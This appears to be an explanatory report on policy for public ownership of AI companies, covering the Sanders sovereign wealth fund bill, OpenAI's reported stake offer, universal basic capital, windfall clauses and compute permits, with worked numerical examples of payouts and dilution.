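A public company competing with three private ones would do more for welfare by behaving like them. The differences are small, though, and full nationalisation gives the highest welfare only because the calculation assumes a government would run every company as cheaply as its private owners do.

The order of decisions matters too. If the public company commits to its output first, it can never do worse than a private company would in its place, because it could always choose the same output. A public AI service might commit first by announcing several years ahead how much capacity it will build.

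A government can also sell part of the public company, so that the company pursues both welfare and profit. *Partial privatization in mixed duopoly* (Matsumura, 1998) found that with one private competitor, neither full public ownership nor full privatisation is best. In the illustration above, welfare is highest when the company weights profit at 20% and welfare at 80%. The company then produces slightly less, its competitor produces slightly more, and total welfare rises from 96.0% to 96.4% of the maximum.

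Later work reaches a similar conclusion in other ways. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) cites a result by Cai and colleagues that a planner that wants to maximise welfare should not use welfare as its objective. It also points out that nearly all this research assumes public and private companies can work out their best strategies perfectly. A new public agency would struggle to do this in a market that changes as fast as AI.

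A public company has less reason to consider profit when new companies can enter the market freely. Poyago-Theotoky reports that Matsumura and Kanda (2005) found that in a domestic market with free entry, it is best for the public company to maximise welfare alone. Entry is easy for companies that host open models and very hard for those that train frontier ones. This suggests that a public host should sell at cost, while a public developer of frontier models might do better to earn some profit.

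A 2012 study by Lin and Matsumura found, however, that a government should keep more of the public company when foreigners own more of its private competitors. Profits that go abroad do not count toward national welfare, so the country loses less when lower prices reduce those profits. By that reasoning, a country that buys most of its AI from American companies has a better case than the United States for a public service that puts low prices ahead of profit.

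## How would a public shareholding in AI companies work, and what would it pay?

A public shareholding gives citizens part of AI companies' profits, and votes if the shares carry them. Unlike a public AI service, it lets the companies set prices and decide who gets access. Americans debated two versions in 2026: a bill to take half of every large AI company, and an offer from OpenAI to give up about 5% of its shares.

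### A tax paid in shares

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. He argues that companies built their models from books, songs, code and conversations that generations of people produced, so the public should own part of the result. He calls this material "a public resource far more valuable than oil" in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

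The bill would tax any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. It counts four activities:

- running large AI data centres
- making chips and other equipment for AI
- developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 operations
- researching or making robots that use AI to work with little or no human control.

The threshold is low for a bill aimed at the largest companies. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in the autumn of 2026, 250 times the threshold, according to figures in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. But a company that gave its models away and earned little from AI would owe nothing. The bill also covers hardware, which matters for the fund's income because most of the profit from transformative AI may go to the owners of compute.

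Companies that combine AI with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Afterwards, an AI company could not own, lend to or share directors with a business outside AI, and no such business could own it. SpaceX would have to part with xAI, only months after a merger that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), helped raise SpaceX's value from $800 billion to $1.25 trillion. Read literally, the rule would also force Amazon and Google to give up their stakes in Anthropic or move them into new companies that worked only on AI. Ninety days is very little time to divide a company the size of Alphabet, but delaying the split would not avoid the tax, which would be due at the deadline anyway.

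A company would have to pay the tax with new shares rather than existing ones, issuing enough for the fund to hold half of the total. A company with 100 shares would therefore issue another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. The company would own the same assets, so each old share would be worth about half as much. If Anthropic had paid the tax at its first-day closing price of $97.17, its share price would have dropped to about $48.60 and Amazon's stake would have fallen from 14.6% to 7.3%.

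Companies that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%. Moving abroad would not help a company that kept its management and much of its business in the United States.

### The cost of raising more money

The fund would keep its half when a company sold more shares, because the company would have to issue one share to the fund for every new share that went to an investor or an employee. The table shows an example in which a company starts with 100 shares, pays the tax and then sells 20 shares to new investors.

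| | Before the tax | After the tax | After selling 20 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier private owners | 100 (100%) | 100 (50%) | 100 (41.7%) |
| Public fund | 0 | 100 (50%) | 120 (50%) |
| New investors | 0 | 0 | 20 (8.3%) |
| Total shares | 100 | 200 | 240 |

Because of the matching shares, the earlier private owners absorb all the dilution. Without those shares, the total would be 220, and the earlier private owners and the fund would each have 45.5%.

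Suppose the company is worth $200 after the tax and then raises $20, making it worth $220. The fund still owns half, or $110. The new investors' shares must be worth $20, or they would not have paid that much. This leaves $90 for the earlier private owners, who had $100 before. They have in effect paid the fund $10 so that the company could raise $20.

The earlier owners would accept this only if the company could more than double the new money. If it spent the $20 on a data centre that added $30 to its value, the company would be worth $230. The fund would have $115, the new investors $20 and the earlier owners $95. The earlier owners would lose $5 even though the investment returned 50%. Without the matching rule, they would have gained $5.

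Companies could avoid the problem by borrowing or reinvesting profits, but the leading developers have relied heavily on selling shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone. The developers also pay their staff partly in shares, and the bill would double the dilution from those shares. If the fund bought its matching shares at the same price as everyone else, the distortion would disappear, but the fund would need a lot of cash.

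R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would deter innovation and give China the lead in AI. The matching rule is the best reason to take this prediction seriously. The initial levy cannot discourage investments that companies have already made, though it may deter investors who expect another levy. It would also discourage investment in start-ups, because investors would know they would lose half the company once its revenue passed $200 million.

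Sanders sees some slowing as desirable. He says in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The dispute over investment is therefore partly about whether slower development would be a loss.

### OpenAI's offer

In April 2026, two months before the Sanders bill, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, the paper suggested a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth.

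A more specific offer emerged over the summer. On 6 June, Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled any terms. On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports a range of 1–5% and conversations going back more than a year.

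Under the plan reportedly being discussed, OpenAI and other leading American developers would each contribute a 5% stake to a single government vehicle. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) compares the plan to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Another possibility is to put shares into "Trump accounts", the government's investment accounts for children, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Axios described the talks as very preliminary and expected any deal to need an act of Congress.

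OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI with the public, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). But investors who spoke to Axios considered the proposed 5% stake a publicity stunt, or a way to win favour with an administration that was deciding when OpenAI could release its strongest models.

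If OpenAI gave the public new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company, every existing shareholder would lose 5% of the value of their holding. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, the nonprofit foundation would lose about $16 billion if it still owned 26%. Roughly a quarter of the gift would therefore come from a charity that already has a duty to serve the public.

### The administration, Anthropic and the state of the talks

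President Donald Trump likes the general idea. He told reporters in June that companies could give away pieces of themselves so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". He also promised that the public would become "very rich", as Zuckerman (2026) recounts in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

The Trump administration has announced shareholding deals with more than two dozen companies, according to Wilkins and Tucker (2026) in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. By July 2026, the government's Intel shares were worth roughly $44 billion, which is about five times their purchase price and about the same as 5% of OpenAI at its March valuation. But households receive gains on government shares only if a law directs the money to them, and no fund exists to pay it out. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth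 fund. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that an executive order can't create one, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes the company's proposal for national wealth funds "with stakes in AI". Axios cites a more recent Anthropic paper that supports universal capital accounts, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, and listed capital accounts as an alternative.

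None of this amounts to support for the Sanders bill or for a 5% donation, so Sanders's claim that the industry backs his idea is overstated. OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested public funds, but not that the government take half of their shares and votes. Elon Musk, whom Sanders also quotes, called only for government cheques.

By early December 2026, neither the bill nor the talks appeared to have produced a public stake in a leading AI developer. The U.S. Senate's official record lists the bill as S. 4825, in the version Sanders introduced. Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation. OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing to the first half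 of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). A donation would probably be easier to arrange before the listing, while the company has fewer shareholders to persuade.

### What would each person receive?

The table divides various stakes among 340 million Americans. The last column assumes the fund pays out 5% of its value each year, the rate in the Sanders bill.

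| Public stake | Value of stake | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, March 2026 ($852 billion) | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI, November 2026 ($1.25 trillion) | $62.5 billion | $184 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic ($3 trillion) | $150 billion | $441 | $22 |
| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $4,412 | $221 |
| 50% of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Nvidia ($8.55 trillion) | $4.3 trillion | $12,574 | $629 |
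| Sanders's estimate for his bill | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $1,029 |

The market values of Anthropic, SpaceX and Nvidia come from ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The $1.75 trillion figure for Anthropic appears to be fully diluted; the shares already issued are worth about $1.3 trillion. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion is a target for a funding round that was still open on 1 December. In September OpenAI had hoped for at least $1.4 trillion, but EconoTimes reports that investors showed less interest than the company expected.

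A 5% stake in each of the two leading developers would pay each person about the cost of one month's chatbot subscription per year. Sanders's fund would pay each person about as much as Alaska's fund paid each resident in 2025.

His $7 trillion estimate implies that the taxable businesses are worth $14 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, including its rocket business, are together worth less than $5 trillion, and adding Nvidia brings the total to only $8.55 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from the AI divisions of companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Those divisions have no share price of their own, so the estimate depends heavily on how one values them.

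The yearly payment is even less certain than the value of the shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the public $350 billion. OpenAI's part, at 5% of its value, would be $62.5 billion, more than its entire revenue.

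An investor who owns part of a growing company that pays no dividend can sell a few shares each year for cash. The bill discourages the fund from doing this by specifying that no payout shall require it to sell. So unless dividends rose enormously, the payments would be far below $1,000 for years, or the government would have to borrow to make them. Congress would also have to approve the spending and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead of cheques.

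Share prices can also move quickly. On its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon and $1.75 trillion at the close. A fund that owned half would have lost $130 billion that afternoon, equivalent to $19 a year for each American. The bill would soften such swings by averaging the fund's month-end values. Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would still bear half of any loss, and households would receive less.

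These sums could become much larger if AI did most valuable work. To pay each American $10,000 a year, a fund that paid out 5% of its value annually would need $68 trillion. Under the Sanders bill, the companies would have to be worth $136 trillion, about ten times Sanders's estimate of their present value. Under OpenAI's proposal for a 5% stake, they would have to be worth $1,360 trillion. A 5% stake would do little to reduce overall inequality, and it couldn't come close to replacing wages in an economy like today's.

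### Votes as public protection

Sanders wants the fund to have control as well as income. He told Roll Call that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, and suggested that the fund's overseers might stop decisions that would destroy many jobs. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block anything that needed a majority but could not pass anything alone.

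Sanders also expects equal representation on each company's board, but owning half the shares would not guarantee it. Anthropic's shareholders fill only three of seven seats in the general vote, and OpenAI's foundation can appoint the entire board. The bill would give the fund half of every class of share, so the fund would probably get half of these special rights to choose directors if they belong to a class of shares. If they rest on something else, such as a contract, it might get few seats or none.

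A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and choose its directors. The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

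The Senate majority leader would write four of the seven lists and the Speaker of the House the other three. Sanders's summary describes the lists as bipartisan, but when one party controlled both houses, its leaders would write all seven. For five of the seats, they would have to consult the opposition's senior member on a relevant committee.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could pursue these goals at the expense of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects political agendas to displace the interests of shareholders and customers. It also worries that other directors might defer for fear of government retaliation, and that suppliers would compete on their relationships with the White House.

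The public could therefore lose income by using its control. Suppose the fund's directors blocked a product that would have added $100 billion to a company's value. The fund would forgo $50 billion, and each American about $7 a year. That loss would be worth accepting if the product would have put many people out of work, but not if it would have cured a disease. Directors who sought only to maximise the fund's value would allow the product even if it put many people out of work, which is a good argument for giving them broader goals.

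Wilkins and Tucker think the debate over "socialism" has obscured the question of whether the public gets any say in how a few companies remake work and public life. They fault the Trump administration for acquiring shares with almost no public debate but defend public ownership itself. They point out that many other countries practise it and that public bodies own parts of Volkswagen and Renault.

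The obvious alternative to shareholder votes is regulation. A law can cover every company, including small ones and foreign ones that sell in the United States, and courts can review how officials apply it. Votes are more useful for decisions that no law anticipated, such as whether to begin training an unusually powerful model. A director may also learn about such a decision before it happens, whereas a regulator may learn only afterwards.

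### The state as owner and regulator

The American government buys AI, taxes and investigates AI companies, and can sue or subsidise them. DeHaven argues that it could not do all this neutrally if it also owned their shares. In June 2026, for example, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to NBC Palm Springs. If a similar delay cut OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value by a tenth, a 5% government stake would lose about $6 billion and a 50% stake about $62 billion.

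The government already has a financial interest in these companies because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. This tax resembles a share without votes, so a 5% stake would not create a wholly new conflict of interest. But a stake has a price visible every day, and officials could see it fall after announcing an investigation.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) worries that companies would use public ownership to buy "political indulgence". Giving up 2% or 5% of a company may cost its owners less than strict regulation or a forced break-up. Kalash would therefore put the shares in a fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and would rule out immunity from competition law, product liability or safety rules.

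Separation would help protect regulators from pressure, but it would not protect Congress. The same legislators would write the laws on AI and approve the yearly payments from the fund. If each voter expected $1,000 a year, a law that halved the value of AI companies would cut that payment by $500. Larger public stakes reduce inequality more, but they also give voters a stronger reason to oppose such a law.

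The same difficulty would arise if AI companies were failing. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have an incentive to make sure they never fail. Failure is a real possibility. Deutscher cites a July 2026 report in The Information that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, which is over 13 times its annual revenue.

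The Sanders bill bars the commission from using the fund's money to rescue any AI company. Congress could still use other money for a rescue, and a later Congress could change or repeal the ban. Kalash would add terms to any public stake that rule out automatic rescues and government contracts designed to keep a company in business. These precautions seem worthwhile, but they might not hold if a large company's collapse threatened both the economy and the public's dividend.

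Public ownership could also protect established companies against new ones. American Action Forum suggests that established companies could use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, or to gain an advantage in winning contracts. Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a fund as protection against regulation and Chinese competition. Taking the same percentage of every developer would stop the government from favouring a single company it owned shares in, but it could still favour the companies it owned shares in over open-weight models.

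### One owner in competing companies

Suppose one AI company cuts its prices and gains $10 in profit, while a competitor loses $12 and customers save much more. The first company's private owners benefit. But a fund that owns half of both companies gains $5 and loses $6, so it is $1 worse off and would have preferred no price cut. If the fund cared only about its own value, it would have a reason to discourage competition across the industry.

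Index funds lawfully own shares in most large competitors, and Google lawfully owns part of Anthropic, so American Action Forum overstates the case when it calls such common ownership generally illegal. However, the Clayton Act, a competition law, prohibits one person from serving on the boards of two competing companies. The fund could appoint different people to each board, but all of them would answer to the same commission and pursue the same goals.

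The bill would forbid the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. The rule also conflicts with one of the bill's main purposes. If the commission thought a new kind of model was too dangerous to release, voting against it at every company would coordinate competitors, but voting against it at only one would leave the others free to release it and take that company's customers. A safety law would avoid this dilemma because it would apply openly to every company.

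### A stake without votes

Kalash favours a passive stake. The fund would have few votes or none, and it would either stay off company boards or appoint independent directors with a narrow financial mandate. This would make it much harder for a government to use its shares to influence what a model may output. Staying off the boards seems safer, because directors who served one fund at several competing companies with only a financial mandate would have an incentive to discourage price cuts.

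Voting rights matter little for a stake as small as OpenAI proposed, since 5% of the votes would rarely decide anything. They matter a great deal at 50%, because a fund that gave up its votes would receive half of the income while private owners kept complete control.

A passive owner also depends on other people to protect its income. If Anthropic overpaid Amazon and Google for computing power, money would move from all its shareholders to those two, and a public fund without votes could do little except sue. The same is true if a company never pays a dividend or keeps issuing shares to others. The fund could keep votes on just these matters and leave safety, competition and employment to the law. This would protect the public's money while avoiding most of the conflicts that active ownership creates.

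How a government acquires its stake affects investment as much as the voting rights attached to it. Kalash suggests governments could take shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) in return for computing time, energy, contracts or research grants. India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer that has received public support. Investors have less to fear from such a deal than from a compulsory levy, because the company can refuse it.

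For the same reason, the public might end up with shares mainly in companies that need help. Intel needed money when the American government took its stake in 2025, and that investment has done very well. But a developer with plenty of private money and its own data centres could decline the offer, and the public would own no part of the company most likely to earn the largest profits.

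## Which other ways of sharing ownership have been proposed?

Some proposals would give shares in AI companies to individuals, to trusts with a fixed purpose, or to the people whose work trained the models, rather than to a government fund. Others would let the present owners keep their shares but claim part of their income, through a promise to share extreme profits or a fee for building machines.

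### A capital account for everyone

Under universal basic capital, a public fund or a personal account holds assets for each citizen, who receives any income from them. The proposals differ mainly in where the assets come from.

According to Growiec and colleagues, Mark Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, proposes requiring large companies to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue everyone an equal number of "supershares". He suggests scaling each company's contribution by the share of its sales made in the country, so that moving abroad would not reduce it. At a rate of 10%, for example, a company worth $1 trillion that made 30% of its sales in the country would owe $30 billion wherever it had its headquarters. To avoid contributing, it would have to give up its customers there.

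In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels prefer individual accounts within a national wealth fund. Their best example is Australia, which has required contributions to workers' investment accounts since 1992. The accounts now hold nearly $4.2 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. But the contributions depend on employment, so someone who lost their job to a machine would make no new contributions.

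Voluntary accounts would help people who can already save. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings, so they want the government to make the first deposits, perhaps from a "data dividend" that technology companies would pay in cash or shares. Consultants to the Berggruen Institute estimated that a 1% tax on large companies' data-dependent revenue in California would raise $434 million a year, based on 2021 figures. That is about $11 per Californian. The tax would raise more now, especially if it covered AI models, but a 1% rate could not build accounts that people could live on.

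Accounts for children start with more money and have longer to grow. Trump accounts begin with $1,000 from the government. If that grows at 7% a year, it becomes about $3,400 by the time the child turns 18, which would help with a year of college but would not replace a wage.

Shares can also give people some control over companies. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals by how much control over capital citizens get. A basic income ranks low, because citizens influence companies only by electing the governments that tax and regulate them. A state fund ranks higher, because the state can vote as a shareholder and still collects dividends if a company moves abroad. Personal shares rank higher still, because citizens vote them directly. The ranking is loose, since a democratic fund that voted all its shares together might give citizens more influence than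 millions of separate small holdings.

Trammell and Ho offer several reasons to distribute ownership rather than cash that people could use to buy shares. People might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated capital might endanger everyone, for instance if a few owners could deploy fleets of autonomous drones. A large fund can also make investments that small savers can't, such as buying into unlisted companies. This last reason favours a common fund over personal accounts, and it matters for AI while OpenAI remains unlisted.

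### Shares that nobody can sell

Growiec and colleagues warn that universal basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could sell or accumulate their holdings. Suppose everyone owns an equal share, and half the population, none of them rich, sell theirs to the richest tenth. The richest tenth would then receive 60% of the income from the shares instead of 10%. The sellers might need the money for a debt or a medical bill, but their children would inherit no shares from them.

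In 1994, the economist John Roemer proposed a model of market socialism that Growiec and colleagues compare to the current proposals. Every adult would receive an equal number of coupons, which they could exchange for shares in mutual funds. The funds would use the coupons to buy shares in companies. Nobody could exchange coupons for money. Share prices in coupons would still rise and fall with companies' prospects, so investors could reward good managers. When people died, their coupons would return to the state, which would issue new ones to the next generation.

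A ban on sales keeps holders from raising money in an emergency. It also gives lenders a reason to get around the ban, since a loan repaid from dividends is much like a sale. The government would probably have to restrict such loans too, as American law already does for Social Security payments. Universal basic capital then looks a lot like a basic income. The main remaining differences are that the payment grows with the capital stock without a new law, and that the holder may have a vote.

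RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) draws a different lesson from Russia in the 1990s, where well-placed buyers quickly acquired the shares that citizens had received. It proposes that the public's stake be held by a collective body that can't easily sell it. This would protect the stake from hasty sales, but not from a government that wants to spend it.

### Trusts with a fixed purpose

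A perpetual purpose trust owns a company to serve a stated goal rather than particular people. Trustees make the decisions, and the company's surplus funds that goal. The clothing company Patagonia adopted this structure to protect its environmental mission. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends that AI companies consider it and suggests that trusts could also give employees board seats and a share of profits.

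Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* presents purpose trusts as an alternative to the Sanders bill. It argues that because people disagree about what AI should do, many trusts with different purposes would suit them better than one fund under a government they may distrust.

The main difficulty is raising money. The Collective Intelligence Project notes that a company under such a trust usually needs positive cash flow before it can borrow or sell shares, and frontier developers spend more than they earn. Investors are also wary of an unfamiliar structure. A less demanding option is a "golden share", which lets an outside body block specified violations of the mission but leaves the income with ordinary shareholders.

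The worry about investors seems partly misplaced, since buyers in Anthropic's stock-market debut accepted the Long-Term Benefit Trust's control of the board. But they might be much less willing to pay for data centres if the trust also took the income.

A trust affects inequality only through its stated purpose. If it had to divide its surplus equally among all citizens, it would work like a public wealth fund. If it had to spend the surplus on conservation, most people's incomes would hardly change. The purpose is hard to alter, which protects it from greedy successors but could leave the trust pursuing an outdated goal after AI had transformed the economy.

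### Shares for the people behind the data

In 2021, a few months after Anthropic's founding, its leaders discussed a memo on paying the people whose data trains AI. The memo treated a trained model as a kind of company in which those people would own shares in proportion to their contributions and be paid once the model made a profit. RadicalxChange reports that the memo recently became public as an exhibit in the lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and that margin notes show Dario Amodei took it seriously.

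No AI company has adopted the idea. RadicalxChange blames competition, because a developer that paid for data would have to compete with others that used the same material for free. American competition law discourages writers and artists from organising to demand payment together. RadicalxChange therefore proposes an exemption that would let them bargain jointly with large developers, with binding arbitration if talks failed. Farmers have had a similar exemption since 1922, and the Trump administration has urged Congress to create one for rights holders dealing with AI companies.

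Developers object that nobody can calculate what each piece of data is worth. One standard measure, the Shapley value, averages what a piece of data adds over every order in which the pieces could be combined. For only 20 sources of data, an exact calculation would require training about a million models, one for each combination of sources.

RadicalxChange replies with a method from Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez that needs only rough estimates. It uses scaling laws, the measured relationships between the amount of data and a model's performance, to estimate how much of the profit is due to data, and the training mixture to divide that share among types of data. Suppose a model earns $10 billion, 30% of that is attributed to data, and code makes up a fifth of the mixture. Programmers would receive $600 million, or $60 each if there were 10 million of them. The mixture is a crude guide,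 because a small amount of rare data may matter a great deal, but using it may still be fairer than paying people nothing for their data.

The more serious problem for inequality is that people would be paid according to how much they contributed. A large publisher would receive far more than a care worker who had written little online, and young children would get nothing. Varoufakis (2024), in *A Tax on Robots?*, avoids this by treating the contribution as collective, much as Sanders does. He would require large technology companies to issue new shares to a public trust that pays a universal dividend.

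RadicalxChange also considers partial common ownership. A developer names a price for its model, pays a public fund a regular fee based on that price, and must sell the model to any eligible buyer who offers that price. Suppose the fee is 5% a year and the model is worth $100 billion to its developer. Declaring a value of $60 billion would save the developer $2 billion a year but risk a loss of $40 billion if a buyer appeared. The developer would gain from understating the value only if the chance of a buyer appearing in any year were below 5%.

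Taiwan used a similar rule for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only buyer. The highest bidder for land is often its most productive user. RadicalxChange concedes that the highest bidder for an AI model may just be whoever can extract the most revenue from it, so it proposes limiting the permitted uses and letting only safety-approved operators bid. A model is also harder to hand over than land, since the seller could secretly keep a copy.

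### A promise about extreme profits

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies promise by contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. The companies would keep their present owners. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe puts the threshold at 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries.

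World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would reach the threshold at about $1.2 trillion in annual profit, more than 20 times OpenAI's current revenue. Under the clause, it would give away at most half of each extra dollar of profit. If a company earned $2 trillion and gave away half of everything above the threshold, it would pay $400 billion, or about $50 for each person in the world.

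A company might sign while nobody knows who will win. If it sees only a 1% chance of reaching the threshold, it can gain some goodwill at little expected cost. Once one company is clearly ahead, the same promise could cost it hundreds of billions of dollars, so it is better to ask early. However, Valenti notes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the proposal has mostly gone unused since its publication. OpenAI made a related promise to cap its investors' returns and later abandoned it.

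Valenti would start with a small fee on the electricity that large AI data centres use, to build the fund before any windfall arrives. At $3 per megawatt-hour, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would pay about $2.6 million. That amount would be trivial for the owner, but the fee would establish a way to collect and distribute money.

The clause could also discourage investment. If a project earns 20%, and the company pays a quarter of that in tax and half of the rest under the clause, its owners keep 7.5%. They might still go ahead with very profitable projects but would drop some useful ones.

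Gaps in the clause's coverage seem more damaging. Ten companies that each earned 0.9% of world output would together take 9% of it and owe nothing. Competition between developers, though otherwise good for customers, makes this more likely. The clause would also miss most of the money if developers signed it but the profits went to chip makers and data-centre owners that had not.

### Permits to build machines

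*AI 2040*, by the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, proposes collecting money when companies build hardware. Under its "Plan A", which it describes as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China agree to cap the production of compute and robots. Companies must buy tradable permits to build either, and the American government pays most of its permit revenue to adult citizens as a dividend. Companies still own the machines and decide how to use them, within the rules of the agreement.

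Permits raise money because the cap keeps robots scarce. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to build and would earn its owner $100,000 over its life, after running costs and a normal return. Without a cap, companies would keep building robots until competition had removed the extra $80,000. A cap would prevent this, so companies would bid up to $80,000 for a permit. The government would collect money that would otherwise go to whoever was allowed to build. Existing robots and chips would also become more valuable, giving their owners a windfall unless old machines needed permits too.

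Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes projected dividends of $45,000 per person in 2032 and $1 million by 2035, while *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steep falls in prices. Paying $1 million to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $270 trillion a year, more than twice what the world now produces. The plan reaches such sums by assuming rapid growth, which Rodriguez and Cox put at about 85% a year by 2032–33, with a limit of one doubling a year.

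The plan's main weakness is that it needs a lasting agreement between the United States and China. If only one country sold permits, companies could build elsewhere, so its fee could not rise much above the cost of moving. *Introducing Plan A* replies that China might welcome an enforced tie in a race it is losing, and that the two governments could check on each other. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres open to inspectors from both sides.

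This plan addresses the technical problem better than the political one. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the people who proposed it give it a 3–15% chance of happening. They also put the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the treaty collapsed, citizens who depended on permit fees could lose that income, while citizens who owned shares would still own them.

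### Shares now or taxes later?

A government could avoid all these arrangements by waiting and taxing whoever gets rich from AI, but Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, see a good reason to acquire shares beforehand. Nobody knows whether or when AI will transform the economy, but shares pay more if it does, so they work as insurance for a government that now relies mostly on taxing wages.

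The table gives an example in which the government taxes wages at 25% and may also own a tenth of all capital.

| | AI changes little | AI transforms the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 120 | 200 |
| Wages | 72 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 48 | 160 |
| Revenue from the wage tax | 18 | 10 |
| Income from a tenth of all capital | 4.8 | 16 |
| Revenue with the shares | 22.8 | 26 |

In the future where the most people need help, revenue falls from 18 to 10 without the shares but rises from 22.8 to 26 with them. A government that buys this insurance on the market pays for the chance that AI will succeed, so if AI disappoints, it would have done better to keep the money.

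Taxing later also has problems. In theory, the ideal tax would be a single, unexpected levy on existing capital, since owners can't undo investments they have already made. Korinek and Lockwood reject it as impractical because investors would fear another one. A permanent tax on ordinary returns to capital would make people invest less. Shares that a government buys, or negotiates for in advance, raise neither concern. A compulsory transfer of shares, like the one in the Sanders bill, is itself a levy on existing capital, so this argument does not support it.

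Some later taxes do better. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant 25% tax on consumption is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth, because $1.25 then buys what $1 bought before. This tax reaches today's fortunes, but collects the money only when the owners spend it. Once the government has to tax AI systems' capital directly, the best yearly rate in a simple version of their model equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4% of the capital's value. If the capital earned 10% a year and companies paid out all their earnings, this tax would raise as much that year as the dividends on 40% of the shares.

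Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* warns that governments may not impose the tax until labour markets collapse, when the people who need payments will have little bargaining power. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people who can't work, above all the elderly. Shares are not perfectly safe either, because a legislature that could cut a basic income could also tax dividends at 100%, though it would have to take something that citizens already owned.

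As an illustration of what a stronger guarantee would involve, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens machines with "kill switches". Citizens could shut the machines down if the government or other owners cheated them, much as workers can strike. Such shutdowns could obviously endanger essential services.

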